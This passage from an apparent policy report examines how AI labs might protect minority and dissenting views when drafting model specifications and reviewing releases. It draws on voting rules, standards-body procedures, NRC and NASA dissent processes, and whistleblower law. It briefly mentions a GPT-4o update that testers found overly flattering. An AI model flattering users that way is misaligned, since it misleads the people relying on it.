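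Afterwards, members privately named the most influential person in their group. Where women were outnumbered, a woman ranked first or tied for first in 13 per cent of groups under majority rule and 25 per cent under unanimity. Where women outnumbered men, the figures were 73 and 53 per cent respectively. The researchers estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59 per cent of the combined effect of rule and composition on influence. In the same experiment, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that women who were few under majority rule faced more negative than positive interruptions, and lost influence in both their own view and that of others.

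Whether a unanimity rule helps the less influential members of a group depends on who is outnumbered. The rule encourages outnumbered members to speak, but they may be people the others already defer to. On a panel of four junior policy staff and one senior engineer, it could add to the engineer's influence. Karpowitz and colleagues recommend unanimity when women are outnumbered and majority rule when they are a large majority.

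These results come from only six to ten groups for each combination of rule and composition, and all the participants were white. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, women still spoke much less than men in groups with three women under majority rule. The experiment measured participation and perceived influence, not whose preferences won. The experiment is better evidence about reviewers with low status than about reviewers with an unpopular opinion.

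### Scoring agreement across opinion groups

Drafting a model specification usually involves more than a yes-or-no choice, so a lab can look for wording that people with different views accept. One tool for this is Polis, an online platform that informed ride-sharing policy in Taiwan. Participants write short comments and vote on one another's, and the software puts people who vote alike into opinion groups. Anthropic used Polis in its Collective Constitutional AI project.

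For each comment, the software calculates (agree votes + 1)/(votes + 2) in every opinion group and multiplies the results. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the extra 1 and 2 set a group's result at one half when nobody in it has voted. Because the results are multiplied, a small group that opposes a comment can greatly lower the comment's score.

| Comment | Agree in the group of 90 | Agree in the group of 10 | Total | Score |
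|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 (86/92 = 0.93) | 2 (3/12 = 0.25) | 87 | 0.23 |
| B | 63 (64/92 = 0.70) | 7 (8/12 = 0.67) | 70 | 0.46 |

Comment B scores twice as high as A, although 17 fewer people support it. But B's lead depends on the software recognising the ten people as a group. If it treats all 100 participants as one group, A scores 0.86 and B scores 0.70. The Computational Democracy Project says in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect the groups.

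Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise Polis for relying on a single division of the participants. They also show that multiplying the groups' approval rates can favour a small group more than one might expect. For example, with groups of 70 and 30, two comments might each have 60 supporters. The first, supported by 60 per cent of each group, scores 0.36 (without the extra 1 and 2). The second, supported by 30 people in each group, has the approval of 43 per cent of the large group and everyone in the small one, and scores 0.43. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores each comment by its lowest approval rate in any group, so it ranks the first comment higher. Organisers usually define Remesh's groups in advance. A lab that knew which of its users had a history of psychosis could define them as a group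 in the same way.

Blair and colleagues propose splitting participants, for each comment, into those who agree and those who disagree, then checking whether other comments win support on both sides. They average the results over all the splits. In tests on French presidential elections and a Polis discussion of Seattle's minimum wage, their rankings changed less than Polis's when votes were missing. However, averaging puts a small minority at a disadvantage because it dilutes each split, and people who disagree with the rest on just one comment affect only one split.

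### A slate of statements

A lab may also want a short slate of statements that summarises what thousands of people think, without forcing them to agree. Justified representation is a minimum standard for such a slate. If n people submit opinions and the slate has k statements, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same possible statement, at least one person must approve of a statement on the slate. With 100 people and five statements, the standard protects groups of at least 20. Protecting a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would require at least 50 statements.

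*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the standard and used a language model to write the statements. Its method assigns each of n participants to one of k statements, with roughly equal numbers for each. If another statement would reach a given level of fit for everyone in a group of n/k people, at least one of them must already have a statement that reaches that level. The method adds one statement at a time, assigns people to it and repeats with everyone else. The language model writes new statements to suit many of the remaining participants and predicts how well a statement fits a participant's opinions.

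In a pilot on abortion policy, the researchers turned the opinions of 100 Americans into five statements and tested them on another 100. In the second group, 84 people said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive for five statements on such a divisive subject, but a sample of 100 is too small to reveal much about a 2 per cent group. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the model performs its two tasks perfectly.

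In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) relaxed that assumption by proving a weaker guarantee that allows for errors, and replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. Their system, PROSE, outperformed four simpler methods on drug reviews and comments about improving a city. It allots space according to how common an opinion is. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, the dissenter gets a tenth of the words, because the researchers consider equal space misleading. This is sensible for a survey of opinion but risky for a list of concerns, where a rare report may need more space. For example, a doctor would want more than a tenth of a page about a dangerous side effect, even if only one drug reviewer in ten described it.

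In March 2025, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* described Fish and colleagues' method as the only one so far with provable guarantees of representation. However, the statements on a slate can contradict one another, whereas a specification has to tell the model what to do. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) also note in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* that justified representation guarantees nothing meaningful when only one option can win. The method therefore suits reporting opinions to a decision-maker, but it cannot choose the final text.

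### A veto in proportion to numbers

In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule for choosing one option that lets each group of voters veto a number of options based on the group's size. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) describes how to calculate that number. With n voters and m options, a group of t voters can veto up to ⌈mt/n⌉ − 1 options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If ten reviewers are choosing among five drafts, a group of three can veto one draft and a group of five can veto two.

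Suppose three of the ten reviewers are clinicians, and the five drafts say how a model should answer questions about suicide. The other seven reviewers all prefer draft A, with B second, but the clinicians consider A the worst. Majority rule would choose A. Under Moulin's rule, the three clinicians can block A but can't impose their own favourite, and the group can settle on B.

A group can block a draft if there is a set of drafts that all its members prefer to it, and the group has enough vetoes to eliminate every draft outside that set. The drafts that no group can block form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that at least one always remains, so the rule cannot deadlock as unanimity can. The full membership can find such a draft by taking turns to strike out the one they each like least. With ten members and eleven drafts, each person strikes out one, and the remaining draft wins.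 But people may lie about their preferences, for instance by striking out a popular compromise to improve their favourite's chances.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach for the Habermas Machine in place of its present rule, which favours majorities. They tested several rules by having a language model play 100 voters of varied backgrounds and rank 100 statements on each topic. They gave each rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then measured how far the winner was from the veto core of the full group, with zero as the best score. On abortion, a rule based on vetoes averaged 0.001, the Habermas Machine's rule 0.011, and a simple count of first choices 0.087, which was worse than choosing at random.

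Statements that a language model wrote to express common ground also scored fairly well, except when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, their average score (lower is better) then rose to 0.28 when the model was given only the topic, and was still 0.11 when it was given descriptions of the voters. The veto rule's score stayed at 0.001. The voters were simulated, so the exact figures may not hold for real people, but a lab should be wary of relying on a model to predict what an unusual group of users would accept.

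The proportional veto does not help a minority when the only choice is between releasing a model and holding it back. With two options and ten reviewers, blocking either option takes at least six people, which is majority rule. The reviewers would need a longer list, such as these five options: releasing the model now, adding restrictions, starting with a few users, testing for another month or cancelling. Three people who all ranked an immediate release last could then block it.

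Counting every option equally gives whoever writes the list a lot of power. If someone adds five slightly different versions of an immediate release, there are ten options, and three reviewers can block only two of the six versions. Chooi and colleagues instead give each option a weight, for example the probability that a language model would write it. If a model writes neutral summaries 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority 1 per cent of the time, even 2 per cent of voters can block the insult. But the participants have to accept the weights as fair, so a lab should not set them on its own.

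A minority may be able to live with any one instruction in a specification but not with all of them together. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) addresses this problem with the example of a university department that adopts ten binding guidelines for supervising doctoral students. Since everyone must follow all ten, no group should have to accept a disproportionate number that it strongly dislikes, even if it likes some of the others. The paper proves that a suitable list always exists. One way to find such a list is to choose a guideline with a rule like Moulin's, remove it from the candidates and repeat. A computer can quickly check a complaint from one particular group, but checking a finished list against every possible group can take impractically long.

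Of these methods, this is the closest to writing a specification, but it treats the guidelines as separate items. In a specification, a rule against discussing methods of suicide may be acceptable only with an exception for clinicians. A lab would have to put the rule and its exception to a vote as a single proposal.

Members of a real minority also seldom agree on everything. Halpern and colleagues offer a version for ballots on which voters approve or disapprove of each option. Under their best rule, if more than a quarter of voters each approve at least three-quarters of the options, at least one of those voters will approve the winner, even if they don't all approve the same options. The guarantee favors people who object to few options, but it also gives voters a reason to approve options they dislike.

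### What vote counts leave out

All these formulas protect a minority only if it is large enough. Two clinicians among ten reviewers cannot block any of five drafts. A slate would need more than 1,400 statements for justified representation to protect the 0.07 per cent of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Polis might not place these users in the same opinion group, because it cannot detect a shared interest that people do not express in their votes.

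The formulas also do not account for what is at stake. Three reviewers who dislike long answers have the same veto as three who fear that a draft will lead to deaths. A lab could ask people how strongly they feel, but some might exaggerate, and users who do not notice a harm would report no concern. It is better to ask separately who could be harmed, how badly, and whether the harm can be undone.

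Under a proportional veto, a group's power to block a draft depends on its size, not on whether it is right, so the vote cannot establish what a model does. A lab can use this veto to choose between acceptable ways of answering a sensitive question, but it should settle factual disputes by testing the model.

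## Written dissent, required replies and appeals

A lone reviewer can rarely block a decision by voting, but an organisation can require someone to answer the reviewer's objection. A complete procedure has four steps. First, the objector writes down the objection in their own words. Second, a named person must answer it in writing but need not accept it, a rule known as a required reply. Third, the organisation attaches both the objection and the answer to the decision, so that everyone who approves it later can read them. Fourth, an objector who finds the answer inadequate can appeal to someone outside the chain of command that made the decision.

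### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can join its working groups, so there is no list of members who could vote, and the groups decide by rough consensus instead. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a group reaches rough consensus once it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all.

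Resnick advises the chair to ask whether anyone cannot live with the proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone agrees, because almost any engineering choice will disappoint somebody. The group then examines the reasons and may change the proposal or persuade the objector that the problem is minor. It may also conclude that the problem is real but not worth fixing. In that case the chair can declare rough consensus despite the objection, but only after judging that the group has really considered it, and the objector is owed an explanation. An objector still unhappy with the outcome can appeal to the area director who supervises the group, and then to two higher IETF bodies.

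Resnick illustrates the rule with two extreme cases. In one, 100 people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus, despite the 100 supporters. In the other, a handful of experts have considered an algorithm that one member favours and explained why they prefer the existing one. The member then recruits 100 colleagues to write in support. If the chair asks each of them for new information and receives none, the chair may declare rough consensus despite their objections.

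An objection also remains open if the person who raised it gives up or disappears. Resnick warns chairs about tired objectors who tell the group to do what it wants, and about pairs of objectors who each drop a valid complaint so that both of their flawed proposals can pass. Keeping objections open could protect the concerns of people who, like Asch's subjects, yield to a majority without being persuaded.

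The method's weak point is the chair, who decides whether an answer is good enough. Resnick's text is advice, not a binding rule, and he concedes that IETF groups quite often let the majority win without considering minority concerns. The method works best when an objector can point to a technical fault. If two people disagree about how frankly a model should discuss suicide, a chair can check that each has answered the other's arguments but can't tell from that who is right.

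### Formal objections and sustained opposition

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, lets reviewers file a formal objection to a decision. For years, the consortium's director or someone he appointed ruled on these objections. The first director was Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web. Van Kesteren (2011), in *My Formal Objection to WAI-ARIA*, calls the process really painful. The working group discussed comments in a committee and replied weeks later, and the director typically sided with the group.

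A council now does the director's job at W3C. W3C (2023) considered appointing a new director, but doubted it could find anyone respected enough to hold so much power. It also rejected the idea of a technical director, partly because formal objections are rarely only technical. Most objections to a model specification aren't only technical either.

When someone objects, W3C assigns a staff member to look for a solution. If that fails, the staff send a report to the council, the original decision-makers and the objector. W3C says the council's members come from its Advisory Board, its Technical Architecture Group and its staff. The council can overrule the objection or sustain it, and sustaining it cancels the decision. Either way, the council must explain its choice in writing. W3C's public index of cases includes one in which the council sustained an objection to declaring a device vibration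 specification obsolete.

The process can be slow. In September 2024 a member organisation objected to the publication of W3C's Privacy Principles, partly because of their effect on competition. The council overruled the objection and published its reasons the following May (Le Hégaret, 2025). The council includes members of the Technical Architecture Group, which had produced the principles, so an appeal like this is independent only if the people who worked on the document step aside.

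The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Committee leaders decide whether an opposition meets that description. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, though they need not succeed. If it doesn't, they record it and proceed. They may therefore do no more than note an objection in the minutes when it comes from a lone specialist without the backing of an industry or country.

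The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) requires organisations that develop standards under its rules to tell each objector in writing what they did about the objection and why. They must also send unresolved objections to the voting members, who can then change their votes. This gives an objector a chance to win support before the decision is final.

### Two procedures at a nuclear regulator

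The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear reactors, has some of the most detailed rules on dissent. Its staff can file a non-concurrence against a draft or a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted. NRC (2020) and NRC (2023) set out the two procedures. The agency shortened the deadlines in March 2026.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
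|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Staff who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft | Almost all staff, and contractors |
| Who investigates | A coordinator | Usually a panel of three |
| Who decides | Normally the manager above the person signing the document | Normally the head of the office that issued the document |
| Appeal | None, but the objector can file a differing opinion later | To the agency's top staff official or the commissioners (employees only) |
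| Time before March 2026 | 59 business days in practice | Target of 135 business days |
| Target since then | 11 to 15 business days | 11 to 21 business days |

Suppose an engineer disagrees with a draft safety review. The engineer fills in a form with the reasons, possible consequences and an alternative, and a supervisor adds comments. If the engineer asked for a written answer, the coordinator summarises the issues and lets the engineer correct the summary, which makes it harder to answer a weaker objection than the one the engineer made. The coordinator then writes the answer on the same form. Colleagues who have approved the draft see the completed form and can withdraw their approval. Except in rare cases, nobody may issue the document until the manager has signed the form. The review continues even if the engineer leaves the agency.

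When a document goes to the commissioners, the form goes with it. In a paper on changes to reactor inspections, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence on one of the proposals. But the person who signs a document can choose not to mention the disagreement in the text, and a busy reader may never open the attached form. Staff can also ask to be taken off the list of people approving a draft. This does not start the procedure, but the supervisor must still tell the others on the list why the name was removed.

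An NRC employee who files a differing professional opinion can suggest people for the panel, which should normally include one of them. The chair cannot be the employee's supervisor or the supervisor's boss, and usually comes from another office. The panel must agree with the employee on a summary of the issues, and it may not consider the employee's motives or qualifications. These are good protections, but the panel only advises. The official who decides usually runs the office whose position is in dispute, so the first decision from outside that office comes on appeal, from higher up in the same agency. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years and can publish it if the employee asks and management agrees.

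Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that the agency had not properly applied the plant's licence after new findings about nearby earthquake faults. The NRC rejected his differing opinion in 2014 and later rejected his appeal. But it published the file, so outsiders could compare his reasoning with the agency's.

### Speed and trust

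Under the 2023 rules, an objector who appealed could wait 227 business days, or more than ten months, for a final answer even if everyone met their targets. An answer that late would be useless in a release review. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General had already found that the agency failed to resolve cases on time under the earlier procedures and that staff did not consider those procedures effective.

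*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that the NRC collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures. Objectors mostly worried about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who ruled on the objections mostly worried about the time involved. The managers broadly agreed that the agency should spend less effort on less important objections without making it harder to object. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) likewise recommended matching the response to an issue's importance for safety.

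The 2026 revision follows this approach. Staff now rank each objection by its safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and free the people assigned to it from other work. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, says reviews will be as thorough as before, but two quick cases cannot show that. The ranking could also disadvantage a lone specialist, whose concern may look minor only because nobody else knows the relevant facts. A lab that copies the ranking should let the objector contest it. Still, two or three weeks is short enough for many release reviews.

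Few people use the procedures. According to King, the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and receives about ten or fewer formal objections. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and 24 decisions on them, but did not report how many led to a change. It also surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there. Nine replied, and all nine felt management had heard their views. Seven said the agency had fully considered those views and that the process had improved the final decision.

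These answers are encouraging, but they leave out anyone who had quit. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes another survey of objectors from the same year, in which only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

In a study of reprisals included in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), about 62 per cent of all staff said in 2015 that they would be willing to use the dissent procedures, and about 15 per cent said they would not. Most of the unwilling feared negative consequences. About half of the staff did not know whether objecting would harm their careers, understandably, since so few had ever seen anyone do it. A lab that wants its staff to trust a new procedure could start by using it for routine disagreements, so that people see it work before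 they need it for something serious.

### NASA after Challenger and Columbia

On the evening before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). They feared the cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about the written advice or the engineers' continued opposition.

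In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but did not send it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA then introduced a formal dissent process. People who disagree with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a higher-level review. For a review, the two sides write a joint memorandum that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. The memorandum goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. The manager's decision becomes part of the project's records, and the dissenter can appeal up to NASA's administrator. If time is short, the two sides can present the case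 orally and write it up afterwards.

The joint memorandum is the most useful part for an AI lab. If NASA had required one in 1986, the people who approved the launch should at least have learned that the engineers opposed it. In a release review, it would separate disagreement about how often a model encourages delusions from disagreement about what rate is acceptable. The process would have helped Rocha less, since he did not send an ordinary email and might not have filed a formal dissent either. NASA also gives senior engineers and safety officials authority that does not come from the project manager, which helps in such cases by making objection part of their job.

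In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off and damage it. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them and explained why he accepted the risk. The two men recorded their dissent but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July. This does not prove Griffin right, since a risky launch usually succeeds, but unlike the people responsible for the Challenger launch, he knew what his experts feared when he made the decision.

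### Dissent that changed nothing

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War. Staff could use it to send disagreements over foreign policy to the department's leaders. The department's Policy Planning Staff had to reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. Dissenters had no independent appeal, and their messages were normally secret.

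That April, Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, forwarded a protest from 20 members of staff against their government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon continued to support Pakistan's government, and Blood lost his post. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said that he had read the message and replied. The withdrawal went ahead, and Kabul fell in August. The department sped up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked with Americans, but it was already planning to do so, so it is hard to tell whether the message had any effect.

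Secrecy makes a dissent channel difficult to judge. Members of Congress saw a redacted copy of the Kabul message only in 2023, after a committee chairman threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* reports that the NRC, unlike the State Department, publishes how often staff dissent, what they dissent about and what happens as a result. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes how senior American diplomats and officers privately told a government inspector that they had serious misgivings about the war in Afghanistan. The public learned of this only when the Washington Post published the interviews in 2019.

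American intelligence agencies attach dissents to their joint assessments. In October 2002, most of them concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence was not compelling. Most agencies also thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium, but the Energy Department, which had the leading experts on that technology, thought they probably were not. Both dissents appeared in the classified document and turned out to be right.

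Congress authorised the war that month. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the document's five-page summary. A public version mentioned that some specialists doubted the explanation for the tubes, but it omitted which agency they worked for and the State Department bureau's broader objection. A dissent in a full report can therefore be lost when someone shortens it. To prevent this, a lab could require every summary of a release review to include each unresolved objection in a sentence the objector has approved.

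The dissenting agencies were also wrong about some things. The State Department's bureau shared the mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the Energy Department agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, despite the department's doubts about the tubes. Because the agencies had recorded their judgments separately, investigators could later see which agency had been right on each question. A lab could use its own records this way to decide whose warnings deserve more attention next time.

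### Published minority opinions

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, publishes minority views in its rulings. In 2021, for example, it upheld the removal of a video of people in blackface as Zwarte Piet (Black Pete), a character in Dutch Sinterklaas celebrations. Most members thought that allowing such images would contribute to discrimination against Black people. A minority saw too little evidence that this post would cause harm. The ruling includes both arguments but does not name the members on either side. Anonymity protects members from outside pressure but prevents readers from checking whether the same people keep dissenting.

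Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts and respond publicly to its general recommendations within 60 days. It does not have to answer the minority's arguments, but once published, they are available to anyone who wants to reopen the question. That can take decades. In 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member of the US Supreme Court to dissent when it allowed racial segregation on trains. The Court ruled against segregation in schools 58 years later.

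An objection to a model specification can reasonably stay open until the next revision, which it can still influence and which may be only months away. An objection to a release has to be answered before the launch, because the harm can begin that day and there may be no later chance to prevent it.

### Does a required reply change decisions?

Almost all of this evidence comes from case histories and staff surveys. Nobody seems to have compared similar decisions with and without a required reply. As with standing red teams, the best-known cases are mostly failures, and successes are easy to miss. If an engineer threatens to file a non-concurrence and a manager fixes the draft, no form is filed. Harrison notes that the NRC cannot count the disagreements its staff settle informally, and that the number of formal objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. NASA measured its process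 only through questions in staff surveys.

Experiments on accountability provide some indirect evidence. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more critically when they know in advance that they will have to justify their judgment to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments to defend their position. This suggests that decision-makers should know from the start that they must reply to dissent, and should write the reply before deciding. Because they already know the objector's opinion, it would help if someone with no known position also read the reply.

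If OpenAI had been required to reply to its testers' concerns before launching the GPT-4o update in April 2025, whoever had to answer would probably have noticed that no test covered the behaviour that worried the testers. That person could have ordered a test or limited the launch, though the update might still have gone out.

There is better evidence that a written record preserves objections and helps hold people responsible than that it changes their minds. The NRC's managers told Harrison that they would keep their procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because they thought staff deserved a formal answer. That is a reasonable view of what an employer owes its staff, but by Arnstein's standard such procedures offer consultation without power. Appeals have more force when whoever hears them can overturn the decision, as W3C's council can.

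A lab could check with fairly little effort whether replies make a difference. It could record each objection, the reply, any change to the decision and what later happened to the model. For minor decisions, it could also require a written reply in a randomly chosen half of cases and compare how often the decision changed. If years of serious objections produced careful replies but no changes, the lab should ask someone outside the company to examine a sample of the objections and replies.

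## Protecting staff and outside reviewers who disagree

An organisation can promise to answer every objection and still receive hardly any, because people can suffer for objecting. An engineer who delays a release may lose a promotion or the goodwill of colleagues, while most of the benefit goes to users who will never know about it.

Fear of speaking up does the most damage when few people know about a problem. Suppose three people have noticed the same fault in a model, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 99 per cent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 20 per cent, that falls to 49 per cent. If only one specialist has noticed the fault, the chance of a report falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

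### Silence and retaliation

Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, did much of the work that made psychological safety a standard idea in management. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, she asked members about psychological safety, including whether their team held mistakes against people. Teams that felt safer asked for more feedback and discussed errors more openly, and teams that did so received better performance ratings. This survey at one company can't show whether safety improved performance, because success may also make a team feel safe.

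Edmondson had earlier compared medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting the best-run teams to make the fewest. Those teams had the highest recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. A lab should therefore be careful about treating a low number of reports as good news.

Employees in ordinary companies often keep concerns to themselves. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with their boss. Many feared that others would see them as troublemakers. James Detert and Edmondson (2011) found that employees also follow unspoken rules, such as not embarrassing the boss in public and not speaking up without solid data. OpenAI's testers would have stayed silent under the second rule in April 2025, when they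 had only a feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off. Other research by Detert suggests that people often stay silent because they expect nothing to change, which is a reason to combine protection with a required reply.

Figures on retaliation are high but hard to interpret. In a survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, 79 per cent of US employees who had reported misconduct said in 2020 that they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 per cent in 2017. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees named as having exposed one, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Employees in the survey judged for themselves what counted as retaliation, and the fraud cases were unusually serious.

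AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Reporting internally therefore does not guarantee protection from retaliation, but the figure does not show that it is riskier than going to a regulator, since most people report internally first. The figure does not come from AI labs, though AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies.

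### What a safe channel needs

A reporting channel needs several recipients, because the person who would normally receive an objection may have made the disputed decision. At least one recipient should be outside the objector's chain of command, and a board member should receive complaints about senior executives.

Staff should also be able to report concerns and answer follow-up questions anonymously. OpenAI's Integrity Line, a reporting service that has run since April 2024, allows this. Anonymity protects staff best when many people know the facts. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, so an anonymous critic of a report could be any of them.

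The channel also needs a rule against retaliation that covers more than dismissal. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), adopted in January, covers demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Without some exclusion, a weak employee could become impossible to manage by filing a complaint, but a manager can also call a punishment performance management. A lab could reduce this risk by having someone outside the team review any dismissal, poor rating or missed promotion in the year after a report.

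Finally, staff must be free to speak after they leave. The Information reports that OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a former employer, to keep equity they had already earned. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, objected in a letter to the company that such clauses restricted people for life. Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI about a separate complaint that its confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged reports to regulators.

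These clauses became public in May 2024. About two weeks later, current and former AI company staff published the "Right to Warn" letter. According to TechRepublic, they asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, create an anonymous channel, support open criticism and end retaliation. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

### What the law adds

A company's promise may be hard to enforce. AIWI points out that internal policies do not create legal rights unless they expressly grant them, and that American employment contracts usually let the employer dismiss people at will. Legislation can give staff a right that does not depend on the company's goodwill.

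California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident of certain kinds, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

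If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This matters because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of EU law in many fields, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of the act itself. Employers with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The directive also protects contractors, job applicants and former employees. Staff can go straight to a public authority, but the directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. As in California, an employer that punishes someone after they make a report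 has to justify the punishment.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 before it passed.

The laws leave large gaps. A tester who found GPT-4o too flattering would probably not have been reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. SB 53 also does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people staff can report to.

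### Two labs' rules compared

OpenAI's policy covers any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Section 4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) covers only possible breaches of that policy, which deals with catastrophic risks.

| | OpenAI, AI safety concerns | Anthropic, breaches of its scaling policy |
|---|---|---|
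| Who receives reports | Managers and colleagues through normal work, Compliance, or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one executive who does not report to that officer, and a board member if the officer is the subject |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes |
| What follows | Compliance and experts review how the decision is being made | Prompt investigation, and correction if the report is substantiated |
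| What the board hears | Compliance may escalate a concern to a board committee | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of substantiated ones involving a material safety risk |
| What the objector hears | That the review has ended | Not specified |
| Retaliation | Prohibited and defined | Anthropic promises protection, without a definition |

OpenAI's rules would have covered the worry about GPT-4o, and Anthropic's probably would not cover a similar worry about Claude. But Anthropic commits to doing more once it receives a report. OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is meant to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation. That check is useful, but Compliance can conclude that the right people have already considered the matter and close the case without answering the objection.

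For misconduct reports, by contrast, OpenAI aims to acknowledge them within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also contact people who reported discrimination or retaliation 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether they have been treated worse for reporting. OpenAI could easily extend these protections to staff who raise safety concerns, though a check that early would miss a promotion refused a year later.

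Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. If it does offer an agreement with such a clause, people may reveal that the clause exists. In its summary of the Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) says that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Neither lab requires a written answer to the substance of a report or offers an appeal outside the company, so an objector has fewer procedural rights than an employee of a nuclear regulator who files a differing professional opinion.

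### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

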